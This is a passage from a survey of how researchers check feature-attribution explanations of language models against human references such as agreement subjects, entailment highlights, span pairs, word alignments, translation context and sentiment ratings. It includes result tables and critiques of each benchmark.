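| The manager that the **skater** *admires* | 90% | 54% | 20% |
| The **customer** that hates the dancer *laughs* | 87% | 46% | 17% |
| The **surgeon** in front of the ministers *laughs* | 84% | 32% | 20% |
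| The **officers** that the parents hate *laugh* | 69% | 16% | 17% |
| The **farmers** smile and *swim* | 99% | 25% | 25% |
| The **senator** knows many different foreign languages and *is* | 81% | 23% | 20% |

Hao also tested two of the relative-clause templates without "that". Across all ten templates, the model was more accurate on those where the subject ranked highest more often, with a correlation of 0.65. Hao concludes that the model's success depends largely on identifying the subject. With only ten templates, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.9.

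Sentences like "The farmers smile and swim" are an exception. The model almost always chooses the correct verb form, but the subject gets the highest score no more often than expected by chance. The high scores fall on "smile" and "and". Two verbs joined by "and" normally have the same subject, so a model can copy the number of the first verb to the second without going back to "farmers". This is a good strategy, but an explanation that reveals it doesn't count as a hit because the subject doesn't have the highest score.

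The word "the" causes a different problem, because it often scores as high as the noun even though it fits both singular and plural nouns. Even in "The senators", which has only two words, the subject scores higher just 65% of the time. LRP may be distributing the scores badly, but Hao also found that the capital letter mattered. When the sentences began with "the" instead of "The", accuracy on sentences like the one about the surgeon fell from 84% to 65%. Hao suggests that a capitalised "The" helps the model guess which noun is the subject, because it nearly always opens a sentence. If so, its high score is partly justified, even though "The" does not mark number.

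On sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", the model did only moderately better than chance, and the subject ranked highest in attribution only as often as expected by chance. Hao accepts that the model cannot handle this structure and that its slight advantage comes from something other than grammar.

### Following the model's mistakes

Ding and Koehn moved the test to larger language models in 2021 and changed what counts as correct. They divide the nouns before the verb into a cue set $C$, which contains every noun with the same number as the verb in the text, and an attractor set $A$, which contains every noun with the other number. If the model predicts the correct number, the explanation passes when the best cue scores higher than the best attractor:

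$$\max_{w \in C} \psi(w) > \max_{w \in A} \psi(w)$$

Here $\psi(w)$ is the score of word $w$. If the model predicts the wrong number, which Ding and Koehn call the alternative case, the inequality reverses. A model that continues "the consultant that loves the parents" with a plural verb has presumably based the verb's number on "parents", and a good explanation should show this.

The alternative case detects methods that highlight the same word whatever the model predicts. Ding and Koehn include one such rule, which always picks the nearest noun. On template sentences, it passes 14% of the tests when the model is right and 86% when it is wrong. The two rates add up to 100%, as they must for any rule that ignores the prediction when both are calculated on the same sentences. A method's result is therefore not very informative unless it scores well in both cases.

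Explanations of language models are harder to check than those of the two-label networks, because the next word depends on more than number. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" explains why the verb is plural, but "polling station" explains why it is "vote" rather than "sing". Ding and Koehn replace the model's last layer with a small classifier, called a probe, and train it to predict only singular or plural, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The gradients then pass only through what the probe uses, so the preference for "vote" over "sing" no longer affects the explanation. A drawback is that the explanation now describes a model with a different last layer from the one that produces text.

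They built four datasets:

- 1,448 sentences from the Penn Treebank, selected from more than 49,000. Every sentence has at least one attractor, and the subject never stands directly before the verb.
- 6,280 template sentences called Syneval, which come from the same source as Hao's.
- 586 passages from CoNLL-2012, a collection in which annotators marked which expressions refer to the same person or thing. The passages can run to several hundred words. Here the model predicts the gender of a pronoun, and the cues are the people of that gender.
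- 1,000 template sentences called Winobias, also about gender, such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where either "she" or "he" could follow.

Gender is a less reliable reference than number. The CoNLL annotations available to Ding and Koehn did not include gender, so they inferred it from pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and, where necessary, a program that guesses a person's gender from their name. Winobias has no correct answers, so Ding and Koehn count "she" as the expected prediction by convention. An explanation passes if it favours the person whose gender matches the model's prediction.

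The table shows the share of tests passed by two of the three models, an LSTM with 162 million parameters and a transformer with 247 million. All three methods multiply the gradient by the embedding. Random scores pass about half the tests.

| Model and method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient×input | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
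| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| Transformer, gradient×input | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

For the LSTM, gradient×input is worse than random on every dataset. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are much better, and which of the two is better depends on the model and the data. On the third model, a QRNN (which mixes recurrent and convolutional layers), integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad on three of the four datasets.

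The models differ most clearly on the long CoNLL passages. The LSTM and the transformer predicted the expected gender about equally often (73% and 76%), but the LSTM's explanations were much worse. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through hundreds of recurrent steps, while attention gives the transformer a more direct route. If so, the poor results come from the attribution methods rather than from the LSTM relying on mentions of the wrong people.

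In the alternative case, where the model is wrong, the transformer's SmoothGrad explanations passed 74% of tests on the treebank, compared with 85% when the model was right. On Syneval the figures were 92% and 88%, so the saliency scores follow the model's errors. Ding and Koehn also tried gradient norms, which are never negative. With norms, SmoothGrad passed 27% of the LSTM's expected cases on Syneval and 96% of the alternative ones, similar to the pattern for the nearest-noun rule.

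### Plausible scores that change with the wording

An explanation that passes the agreement test may still be unstable. Ding and Koehn ran their noun-swapping test on the template datasets and measured the correlation between the scores before and after each swap. The test assumes that the model treats both sentences alike, which is plausible for a swap between "aunt" and "sister" but hard to verify.

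For the LSTM on Syneval, SmoothGrad passed 95.0% of the agreement tests and integrated gradients passed 88.8%, but integrated gradients was more consistent. In the expected case, its correlation was 0.736, compared with 0.481 for SmoothGrad. Even plain gradient×input, which did badly on the agreement tests, reached 0.532. On the transformer, SmoothGrad was both the most plausible and the most consistent, with a correlation of 0.604 compared with 0.521 for integrated gradients.

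The two tests can diverge because the agreement test compares only one cue with one attractor, while the correlation covers every word. In one example, the QRNN's SmoothGrad scores correctly ranked "grandmother" above "grandson", but the scores of the other words changed when Ding and Koehn swapped the nouns. Conversely, the QRNN's gradient×input scores followed a stable pattern but favoured the wrong noun each time.

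The correlations were generally lower when Ding and Koehn compared each model with a smaller copy trained to imitate it. For the transformer, SmoothGrad's correlations were 0.58 to 0.69 in the expected case, although the copy had 4 layers instead of 16. For the QRNN, whose copy was just one layer shallower, they were 0.01 to 0.14. A copy that gives similar answers may still compute them differently, so low correlations do not prove that the explanations are wrong. They do show that little can be inferred about one model from a result for a slightly different one. On the agreement test, the smaller QRNN did better than the original, with integrated gradients passing 98% of the Syneval cases instead of 80%.

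### Why this form and not the other

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, isolate the grammatical question more simply than a probe, which needs training data and a new layer. They ask why a model predicted one word instead of another. Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient×input typically gives the highest score to the last word, "from", because it rules out every verb form without "-ing". But "from" does not explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking", which also end in "-ing". The important word is "dog" when "barking" is contrasted with "crying", and "stop" when it is contrasted with "walking".

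To get a contrastive explanation, Yin and Neubig subtract the score of the rejected word $y_f$, which they call the foil, from the score of the predicted word $y_t$, and explain the difference:

$$S^*_{GI}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\bigl(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\bigr) \cdot x_i$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a word and $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$. For gradient×input and for erasure, which replaces a token's embedding with zeros, the result equals the explanation for the predicted word minus the explanation for the foil, so a token that supports both words equally gets a score of zero. For the gradient norm, the gradients have to be subtracted before taking the norm, because subtracting the two norms generally gives a different result.

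Yin and Neubig tested this on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other, which differs by one word, is not. Three of the five phenomena they chose are forms of agreement. For "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the reference is the subject "sketch". For "Many teenagers were helping themselves", it is "teenagers", and for "Craig explored that grocery store", it is "that", because "that" rules out "stores". They used rules, a parser and a program for resolving pronouns to locate these words. They tested GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion.

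Contrastive scores matched the reference better overall than ordinary scores did, for both models and on all three measures, including mean reciprocal rank. Ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the reference word and the predicted word.

The improvement does not mean that the contrastive method describes the model more accurately. The reference covers only grammar, while an ordinary explanation covers more, so an ordinary explanation scores badly even if it is right. High scores for "from" in the dog example are not mistakes. Yin and Neubig established that a grammatical reference is a fair test only for an explanation of a grammatical choice. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) generalizes this point, arguing that no single standard can judge attribution methods for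 models that generate text, and that each evaluation has to match the question the explanation was meant to answer.

### Natural sentences and transformers

BLiMP sentences are short and artificial. In 2025, Arras and colleagues returned to Wikipedia, using sentences with one to four attractors between the subject and the verb. A parser identified the subject. They kept 28,786 sentences after removing 46 whose singular and plural verb forms were identical, 1,005 in which the parser did not find an ordinary subject, and 148 in which it did not recognise the verb as present tense. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, and explained the difference between a model's scores for the two verb forms, as Yin and Neubig had proposed. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and the newer Llama 3 models are small, with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

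The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject. ALTI-Logit is missing for BERT because it would need a major redesign to work with that type of model.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3, 1B | Llama 3, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
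| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

The best method changes with the model family. ALTI-Logit is clearly the best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3, so good results on GPT-2 are a poor reason to choose a method for Llama 3. The simple gradient norm is slightly better than AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model but falls below chance on the larger Llama model. Arras and colleagues cannot yet explain these differences, since the models have largely similar components.

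Gradient×input found the subject in up to 81% of cases on the small networks of 2018, but it does no better than random scores on GPT-2 small and only a little better on GPT-2 XL. Yin and Neubig, using a GPT-2 of the same size as GPT-2 XL, found that contrastive explanations mostly beat random scores. The sentences may explain part of the discrepancy, since a long sentence with several attractors leaves more room for noise than a short template.

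Per-token accuracy ranks the methods differently. Arras and colleagues write that the gradient norm is the best method on this measure, but their table shows gradient×input ahead on all six models, with 0.50 to 0.61, compared with 0.50 for random scores. The gradient norm, which has no negative scores, gets only 0.04 to 0.15. Since the top method does little better than random scores, the ranking reflects the measure more than the methods, and Arras and colleagues consider the measure's assumption about signs inadequate.

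They include only sentences on which the model predicted the right verb form, which make up 92% to 97% of the total. They have no equivalent of Ding and Koehn's alternative case, so the results don't show whether ALTI-Logit or AttnLRP would point to the attractor when it caused the model to predict the wrong verb form.

### Errors in the reference

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit and tested it on agreement, where it matched the reference better than any other method they tried. Its mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60. Arras and colleagues later measured 0.81 for the same method and model, and traced the difference to the reference. Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each sentence, which is often the subject of a different verb. In "When the dogs bark, the owner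 of the houses complains", for example, this would mark "dogs" as the reason for "complains".

A mistake in the reference had therefore lowered an accurate method's score by about 0.2. This is twice the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP on GPT-2 small, so an error of this size could easily hide a real difference between methods or create a false one.

Parsers make mistakes, and Wikipedia contains misspelled and ungrammatical sentences. Arras and colleagues acknowledge the parser errors but believe these problems do not noticeably affect the comparison between methods. Random errors would lower every good method's score by about the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But parsers tend to make mistakes on long and ambiguous sentences, where attribution methods are also most likely to differ. Checking a sample of sentences by hand would show how much this matters.

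Even a correct parse can mark a word that does not determine the verb's number. In "A number of problems remain", the head of the subject is the singular "number", but the plural verb agrees with "problems". In "The cat and the dog are asleep", many parsers attach the verb to "cat", although "are" is plural only because of "and the dog". Such cases are rare enough to do little harm in a large dataset, but a reader who looks at individual explanations will come across them.

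### Correct predictions without the subject

Poerner and colleagues discuss a sentence that begins "few if any events in history are". The subject of "are" is "events", but "few" is also a reliable sign of the plural. Both of their criteria count an explanation that ranks "few" highest as a miss, because "few" is neither the subject nor a noun. Ding and Koehn's test would ignore "few" and compare only "events" with "history". The top-2 pointing game of Arras and colleagues would count the same explanation as a hit if "events" ranked second.

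Poerner and colleagues conclude that the absolute accuracies deserve some scepticism but that comparisons between methods remain valid. The comparisons are valid only if sentences like this one lower every method's accuracy equally. If the network uses "few", a method that detects this loses a point, while a less sensitive method that always favours nouns does not. The bias is probably small when the leading methods reach 0.9 and the next best are far behind, but it could matter when two methods are within a few points of each other.

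BERT also processes the words after the verb, which can contain evidence that the reference leaves out. If the sentence continues with "their" or "themselves", BERT could infer the verb's number from that word.

Ding and Koehn found a harder case with the smaller copy of their transformer. Given the text "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the model correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three attribution methods gave the highest score to "recovery", the only other singular noun. This explanation passes Ding and Koehn's test, which accepts any noun with the right number, but it would fail a test that accepts only the subject. The agreement between the methods suggests that the model relied on "recovery", though all three use gradients and might share an error. A more direct check would be to change "recovery" to "recoveries" and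 run the model again. If the prediction switched to plural, the model's original correct prediction had depended on the wrong noun.

Sometimes a model's supposed error is not an error. Hao's LSTM often preferred "like" to "likes" after a singular subject, and leaving out the sentences with this verb raised accuracy on one template from 85% to 93%. But "like" can also be a preposition in that position, as in "The customer that loves the dancer like a brother". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) points out the same ambiguity in "The officer", which can continue with "experiences joy" or "experience is overwhelming". If a model sees only the words before the verb, its input doesn't settle which kind of sentence it is processing. In such cases, an analyst may search for the attractor that misled the model when there was none.

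Newman and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on which verbs a test includes. With the few verbs in the usual templates, GPT-2 XL chose the right form in 89% of sentences like "The mechanic said the manager laughs". With more than a thousand verbs, accuracy fell to 65%. Models did better on verbs to which they assigned high probability in the context. The attribution tests mostly use common verbs such as "is" and "are", so a finding that GPT-2 relies on the subject for these verbs may not hold for "swims" or "admires".

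*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models still have trouble with agreement in complex structures that people also find difficult, and suggests that the models may rely on narrower patterns instead of one general rule. The grammatical subject is therefore a weaker standard for judging attributions in such sentences, even though these sentences best separate a good attribution method from a rule that picks the nearest noun.

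### Agreement tests without a marked subject

One way to avoid the problem is to keep agreement as the task but drop the subject as the reference. *RelP* (2025) uses relevance scores to find the internal parts of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, that produce the correct verb form. The evaluation then tests whether these parts are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour and whether the behaviour breaks down without them. Removing a few of the selected internal features reduced performance drastically, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons. With this approach, researchers do not have to decide in advance which word the model should use, but they also do not learn which word it used.

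Researchers have also used contrastive explanations on tasks without a grammatical reference. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies them to the failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks, including tests of instruction following. Two annotators examined each explanation and classified the outcome. They initially agreed on 71.4% of 21 instruction-following cases (95% confidence interval 50.0% to 86.2%). After they discussed their differences and clarified the categories, agreement on the outcomes rose to 88.2%.

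## Semantic annotations: entailment, translation and context across sentences

Usually only one word in a sentence can determine a verb's number, but judgments about meaning rarely depend on a single word. Several words, some of them in a different sentence, may contribute to a reader's decision that one sentence contradicts another, or that an English "it" should become "elle" in French. As references for such cases, researchers have used highlighted words, pairs of phrases, links between a text and its translation, and marked passages of earlier dialogue.

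### Highlights for entailment

Kamp and colleagues' experiments use natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). For example, "All workers joined for a French dinner" entails "All workers joined for a dinner". The SNLI collection contains about 569,000 such pairs. In an extended version, e-SNLI, annotators who knew the label highlighted the words that justified it.

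Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, applied eight attribution methods to BERT models trained on SNLI and used average precision to compare the results with these highlights. They also tested whether a method explains a sentence pair and its translation in the same way, using two multilingual models trained only on English pairs. An alignment program links each English word to its counterparts in the translation. For example, "8pm" corresponds to the German "20" and "Uhr", so the scores of those two words are added. They then computed the rank correlation between the English scores and the aligned translation scores, averaged over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. Zaman and Belinkov prefer this to deletion tests because a translation is ordinary text, whereas a sentence with words deleted is unlike the training data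 and may disrupt a model's predictions for that reason alone.

The table shows both results for explanations of the predicted label. When a method produces one score for each number in the embedding, Zaman and Belinkov combined the scores using either the mean, which keeps the sign, or the norm, which ignores it.

| Method | Agreement with e-SNLI highlights | Correlation across languages |
|---|---|---|
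| Gradient, norm | 0.653 | 0.566 |
| Gradient×input, norm | 0.651 | 0.720 |
| Gradient×input, mean | 0.395 | 0.059 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.633 | 0.610 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.473 | 0.188 |
| Occlusion | 0.547 | 0.148 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.522 | 0.228 |
| LIME | 0.407 | 0.042 |
| Embedding only, norm | 0.437 | 0.697 |

How the scores are combined matters more than which gradient method is used. With the norm, all three methods are within 0.02 of each other on the e-SNLI highlights, but with the mean, gradient×input drops by 0.26. One likely reason is that a signed ranking puts a word that counted strongly against the label at the bottom, even if annotators highlighted it.

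LIME's result is hard to interpret. The comparison has no row for random scores, but the ERASER baseline of 0.357 for e-SNLI suggests that LIME's 0.407 may be little better than chance. LIME beat the gradient method in ERASER, but Zaman and Belinkov found the opposite. The studies used different models, and Zaman and Belinkov ran LIME on only 50 altered copies of each text, which is not many for fitting a weight to each word of two sentences.

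Zaman and Belinkov conclude that the most plausible method is not the most faithful one, but the plain gradient leads gradient×input on plausibility by only 0.002. In the cross-language test, the "embedding only" method (last row of the table) has the second-highest correlation. This method takes the norm of each word's embedding and ignores the model's output, so it cannot explain a prediction. A high correlation can therefore come from stable properties of the words themselves. Gradient×input also contains the embedding as a factor, which may account for part of its lead on this test.

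### Highlights carried into other languages

Human highlights for entailment were available only in English, so Zaman and Belinkov generated highlights automatically for the 15 languages of XNLI, a translated collection of sentence pairs. They ran the gradient method on the English pairs, kept the words that scored above a threshold that had worked well on e-SNLI, and used word alignment to transfer the selection to the other languages. The highlights in the resulting dataset, e-XNLI, come from one attribution method, although they look like human highlights. Testing other methods against them would mostly measure how closely those methods resemble the gradient method.

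When applied directly to the translations, the same method matched the transferred highlights with an average precision between 0.543 for Chinese and 0.932 for Thai. The Thai figure is suspicious, since one of the two models, multilingual BERT, labelled only 55% of the Thai pairs correctly, and the average correlation between English and Thai scores was only 0.14. Better evidence comes from people correcting the highlights of 30 examples in each of four languages. The F1 between the original and corrected highlights was 0.68 for Arabic, 0.74 for Turkish, 0.79 for English and 0.85 for Russian. These values are probably somewhat too high, because people editing existing highlights tend to keep more of them than they would have marked from scratch. Zaman and Belinkov themselves advise caution in using the dataset.

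### Evidence that lies between two words

For the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", "running" is evidence of a contradiction only in combination with "walking". If an attribution method gives high scores to "women", "running", "men" and "walking", those scores don't show whether the model compared the right words with each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the same problem in fact-checking. The highest-scoring words for a claim might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but this list doesn't show whether the model connected "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence.

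The example about running comes from *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023), which introduces SpanEx, a reference dataset of such connections. SpanEx covers 3,865 sentence pairs from SNLI and 3,206 fact-checking pairs. Three annotators, who knew each pair's label, connected a span in one text with a span in the other and classed the relation as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a more general term, as "dinner" is for "French dinner"). They marked the largest spans that fitted a relation, such as "are running" and "are walking", and then any smaller ones inside them, such as "running" and "walking".

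The label limits which relations can occur. A contradiction must contain at least one antonym pair. In an entailment, every part of the hypothesis must have a synonym or a more specific expression in the premise. In a neutral pair, the hypothesis must either be more specific than the premise or contain a part with no counterpart in the premise.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether six trained models relied on the connections that people had marked. They compared the marked pairs of spans with random pairs and with pairs in which one span was marked by people and the other was random. The half-random pairs are the more informative comparison, because replacing the premise span with a random one would make no difference to a model that predicted the label from the hypothesis alone, as can happen on SNLI. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models use connections consistent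 with human reasoning and depend more on the ones the annotators agreed on.

### Scoring pairs of spans

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, used SpanEx to compare explanations based on single words, pairs of words and pairs of spans. Word-pair scores can come from attention weights between the two words or from pairwise versions of SHAP and integrated gradients. To form spans, they treated words as points in a network and used the pair scores as the strengths of the links between premise and hypothesis words. A standard community-detection algorithm then grouped strongly linked words. Neighbouring words in a group formed spans, and the score of two connected spans was the average of the word-pair scores between them. Since a pair of spans contains more words than a pair of words, they adjusted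 the selections so that every type of explanation covered the same number of words.

They measure agreement with people at two levels, both with average precision. At the interaction level, they check whether an explanation includes the word pairs that people marked. At the token level, they split the pairs and check only whether each word appears anywhere in the human annotation. Suppose an explanation connects "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men". All four words are in the human annotation, so the explanation gets a perfect token-level score even though both connections are wrong.

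The table shows BERT's results on SNLI, in percent. It includes only scores based on attention because these agreed best with people for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Interactions | Interactions, random | Tokens | Tokens, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of spans | 57.40 | 33.82 | 78.26 | 76.96 |
| Pairs of words | 37.02 | 23.42 | 79.60 | 74.96 |
| Single words | – | – | 77.62 | 76.33 |

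The 57.40% for interactions is 23.6 points above chance, while the 78.26% for tokens is only 1.3 points above. Random choices do so well at the token level because the annotated pairs together cover most of the words. The random result for interactions is also surprisingly high, since a random pair of spans should rarely coincide exactly with a human one, so partial matches probably count as well.

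Sun and colleagues conclude that explanations made of pairs agree better with people than explanations made of single words, and most of their results support this. Across two models, two datasets and three attribution methods, the single-word explanations beat random selection in only 2 of 12 cases, both times by less than 1.5 points. They may still represent the models accurately. If nearly every word belongs to the reference, an accurate explanation that concentrates on the few decisive words gains little in average precision, which also depends on the order of all the remaining words.

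The advantage of pairs also varies with the attribution method. With SHAP, span pairs for BERT on SNLI reach only 30.18% at the interaction level, which is below chance. On the fact-checking data, which has longer texts, BERT's best result is 28.12%, compared with 19.33% for random pairs.

### Word alignments as a reference for translation

Most words in a model's translation correspond to words in the original, and translators and linguists can mark these correspondences by hand. An attribution method can produce the same kind of links by scoring the original words for each translated word and linking it to the one with the highest score.

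Aligners often distinguish between links they are sure of and links that are merely possible, for instance when an idiom has no word-for-word equivalent. The usual measure, the alignment error rate, takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of links under test, $S$ the sure links and $P$ all the human links, including the sure ones. A perfect score is 0, and $A$ can reach it with or without the links marked only as possible. None of the entailment references makes a similar allowance for doubtful words.

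Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) argue in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that Transformers learn interpretable word alignments, despite their reputation for not doing so, and that a suitable attribution method reveals them. When they made the models reproduce a given translation, saliency scores produced better alignments for some systems than fast-align, a dedicated alignment program. When the models translated freely, the saliency alignments agreed well with those from automatic tools, which served as the reference because nobody had aligned the new translations by hand.

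Word alignment links words that mean the same, but the choice of a word can also depend on other words. When "the house" is translated as "la maison", "la" is aligned with "the", but it is feminine because of "maison". An accurate explanation of why the model wrote "la" instead of "le" might therefore give the highest score to "house" or "maison", which would count as an error when checked against the alignment. Alignment is better suited to checking which word the model is translating than why it chose that translation.

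### Words that depend on earlier sentences

Translating the English sentence "Hand me that bow" into French requires context. "Bow" should be "arc" after a question about shooting something and "ruban" after an offer to help with wrapping. Alignment would link either French word to "bow", but the reason for choosing it is in the previous sentence.

PECoRe, a two-step framework that Sarti and colleagues proposed in 2023, searches for such reasons without requiring a person to choose the output word in advance. In the agreement tests, by contrast, researchers know beforehand that they want to explain "are".

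In the first step, the model translates a sentence together with the sentences before it. In one example, the result is "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?", with a feminine "they"). The model then processes the same French words again without the context. At every position there are now two probability distributions over the next token, $P_{\text{ctx}}$ with context and $P_{\text{no-ctx}}$ without it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much they differ:

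$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{y} P_{\text{ctx}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y)}$$

A token counts as context-sensitive if its difference is more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average. In this example, that token would be "elles", since without context the model is more likely to produce the masculine "ils".

The second step explains each of these tokens with a contrastive attribution. It contrasts the model with context against the model without it, where Yin and Neubig contrasted "are" with "is". For each context word, the analyst calculates how much the divergence changes when the word's embedding changes slightly, and again selects the words that stand out. The result is a list of pairs, each consisting of an output word and a context word that influenced it.

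Sarti and colleagues tested this on 650 English-French examples in which people had marked both the ambiguous word and the words that determine its translation. Of these, 250 come from film and television subtitles and concern the gender of pronouns. The other 400 are hand-crafted and cover pronouns and ambiguous words like "bow". They first trained three translation models to use up to four preceding sentences.

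For the first step, the divergence did at least as well as measures that look only at the probability of the chosen word. The share of total importance that falls on the context did poorly, so measuring how much the model attends to context overall is not enough to find the right sentences for explanation. For the second step, gradients were the most robust choice, although results varied widely between examples. The best single set of attention weights was competitive only when researchers used the annotations to choose it and also supplied the correct output words. When PECoRe found the output words itself, performance dropped more for the attention weights than for any other method.

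### When the marked context was not needed

After the additional training, the largest of the OpusMT models translated the ambiguous pronoun correctly in 83% of the subtitle examples, up from 16%. It needed the context in 58% of the examples and chose the correct pronoun without it in the other 25%, for instance because it defaults to the masculine and the masculine was correct. For ambiguous words like "bow", the model was correct in 38% of cases and needed the context in only 10%.

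In the examples where the model didn't need the context, an attribution method may be right to give low scores to the words that people marked. Sarti and colleagues therefore report the first step separately for the examples that depend on context, where it agrees better with the annotations. The same precaution would make sense for entailment, where a model can sometimes guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

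The annotations were also incomplete, because the annotators had marked only the gender of pronouns. In one subtitle, the model translated "your chest" with the formal "votre", and PECoRe marked "votre" as context-sensitive because the earlier French dialogue used the formal "you". Sarti and colleagues accept this as correct, but the evaluation counted it as an error. They therefore consider their results for the first step a lower bound.

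On Wikipedia-style text without annotations, PECoRe found influences that an annotator would be unlikely to mark. One model translated a rugby score of 26-00 as "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence contained the time "10:00". Another translation referred to a king and Madam Elizabeth with the feminine "elles", which PECoRe traced to a "mob of market women" in the sentence before. Human annotators would have marked the king and Madam Elizabeth, the people the pronoun refers to, so this explanation would count as an error against their annotations. These examples were selected as illustrations. A simple check of the first would be to change "10:00" to "ten o'clock" and translate again.

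### Where meaning leaves the reference open

The SpanEx annotators often marked different spans. In the SNLI part, they marked 13,164 different pairs of longer spans, of which 24% were marked by all three annotators and 52% by only one. Many of these disagreements are about boundaries. If two pairs count as the same when they share at least one word on each side, all three annotators agree on 65%. For the shorter spans, the figure is 20% even with this lenient matching. Ray Choudhury and colleagues believe the annotators gave complementary reasons rather than contradicting each other. An explanation could therefore match one competent annotator's spans perfectly and another's hardly at all.

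When annotators chose the same longer spans, they mostly agreed on the relation between those spans, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85. Agreement was easier because they knew the label and had rules for each one, such as the rule that an antonym could occur only in a contradiction.

Neutral pairs are the hardest to annotate, because the label depends on information that is missing from the premise. If the premise is "Two women are running" and the hypothesis is "Two women are running for charity", a reader can highlight "for charity", but the premise has no matching word to highlight. In SpanEx, the annotators did not mark these unmatched spans, and a program added all of them afterwards.

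Semantic references also tend to favour certain kinds of words. Kamp and colleagues' 2024 study of entailment explanations found that attribution methods systematically select different classes of words, and that the methods closest to the human highlights favour similar classes. The plain gradient, for example, favours nouns over articles. People rarely highlight "the" as a reason for a contradiction, so a method that favours nouns and verbs for any reason will agree with them fairly often. Ding and Koehn's agreement tests are less affected by this, because the cue and the attractor are both nouns and a general preference for nouns doesn't distinguish them. For entailment, a baseline that ranks nouns, verbs and adjectives above all other words, without using the model, would show how much of the agreement with human highlights comes from this preference.

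## Sentiment annotations: word lists, labelled phrases and mixed documents

Words like "superb" and "dull" express an opinion almost wherever they appear, which seems to make sentiment an easier case than entailment. Surrounding words can still reverse that opinion, as in "not bad at all", which is praise although its only opinionated word is negative. Researchers have checked sentiment explanations against lists of opinionated words, ratings of every phrase in a sentence, and texts assembled from several reviews. These standards can differ on whether a given score for "bad" is correct.

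### Word lists

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words with a rating for each, such as positive for "superb" and negative for "bad". To use it as a reference, an analyst looks up every word of a text and marks those whose rating matches the text's label. This takes no new annotation, but a word has the same rating wherever it occurs. In "not bad at all", the lexicon rates "bad" as negative and no word as positive. If a classifier correctly labels the phrase positive, there are no marked words to compare with the explanation.

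Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, learned their word list from data instead. They trained a linear classifier that adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, and correlated its weights with attribution scores for an LSTM trained on the same task. On film reviews, the linear classifier was 83.2% accurate and the LSTM 87.2%. The weights reflect how the dataset uses words, but they have the same weakness as a lexicon. An LSTM can do more than add up words, and when it does, an accurate explanation will differ from the list. For example, "favorite" has a weight in the 93rd percentile, but "used to be my favorite" is negative.

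### Ratings for every phrase

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, collected ratings for phrases as well as words. They took short excerpts from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and used a parser to divide each sentence into nested phrases, down to single words. Their Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 11,855 sentences and 215,154 different phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive. Raters saw the phrases in random order and without the rest of the sentence, so that the surrounding text could not influence them. They rated most short phrases as neutral.

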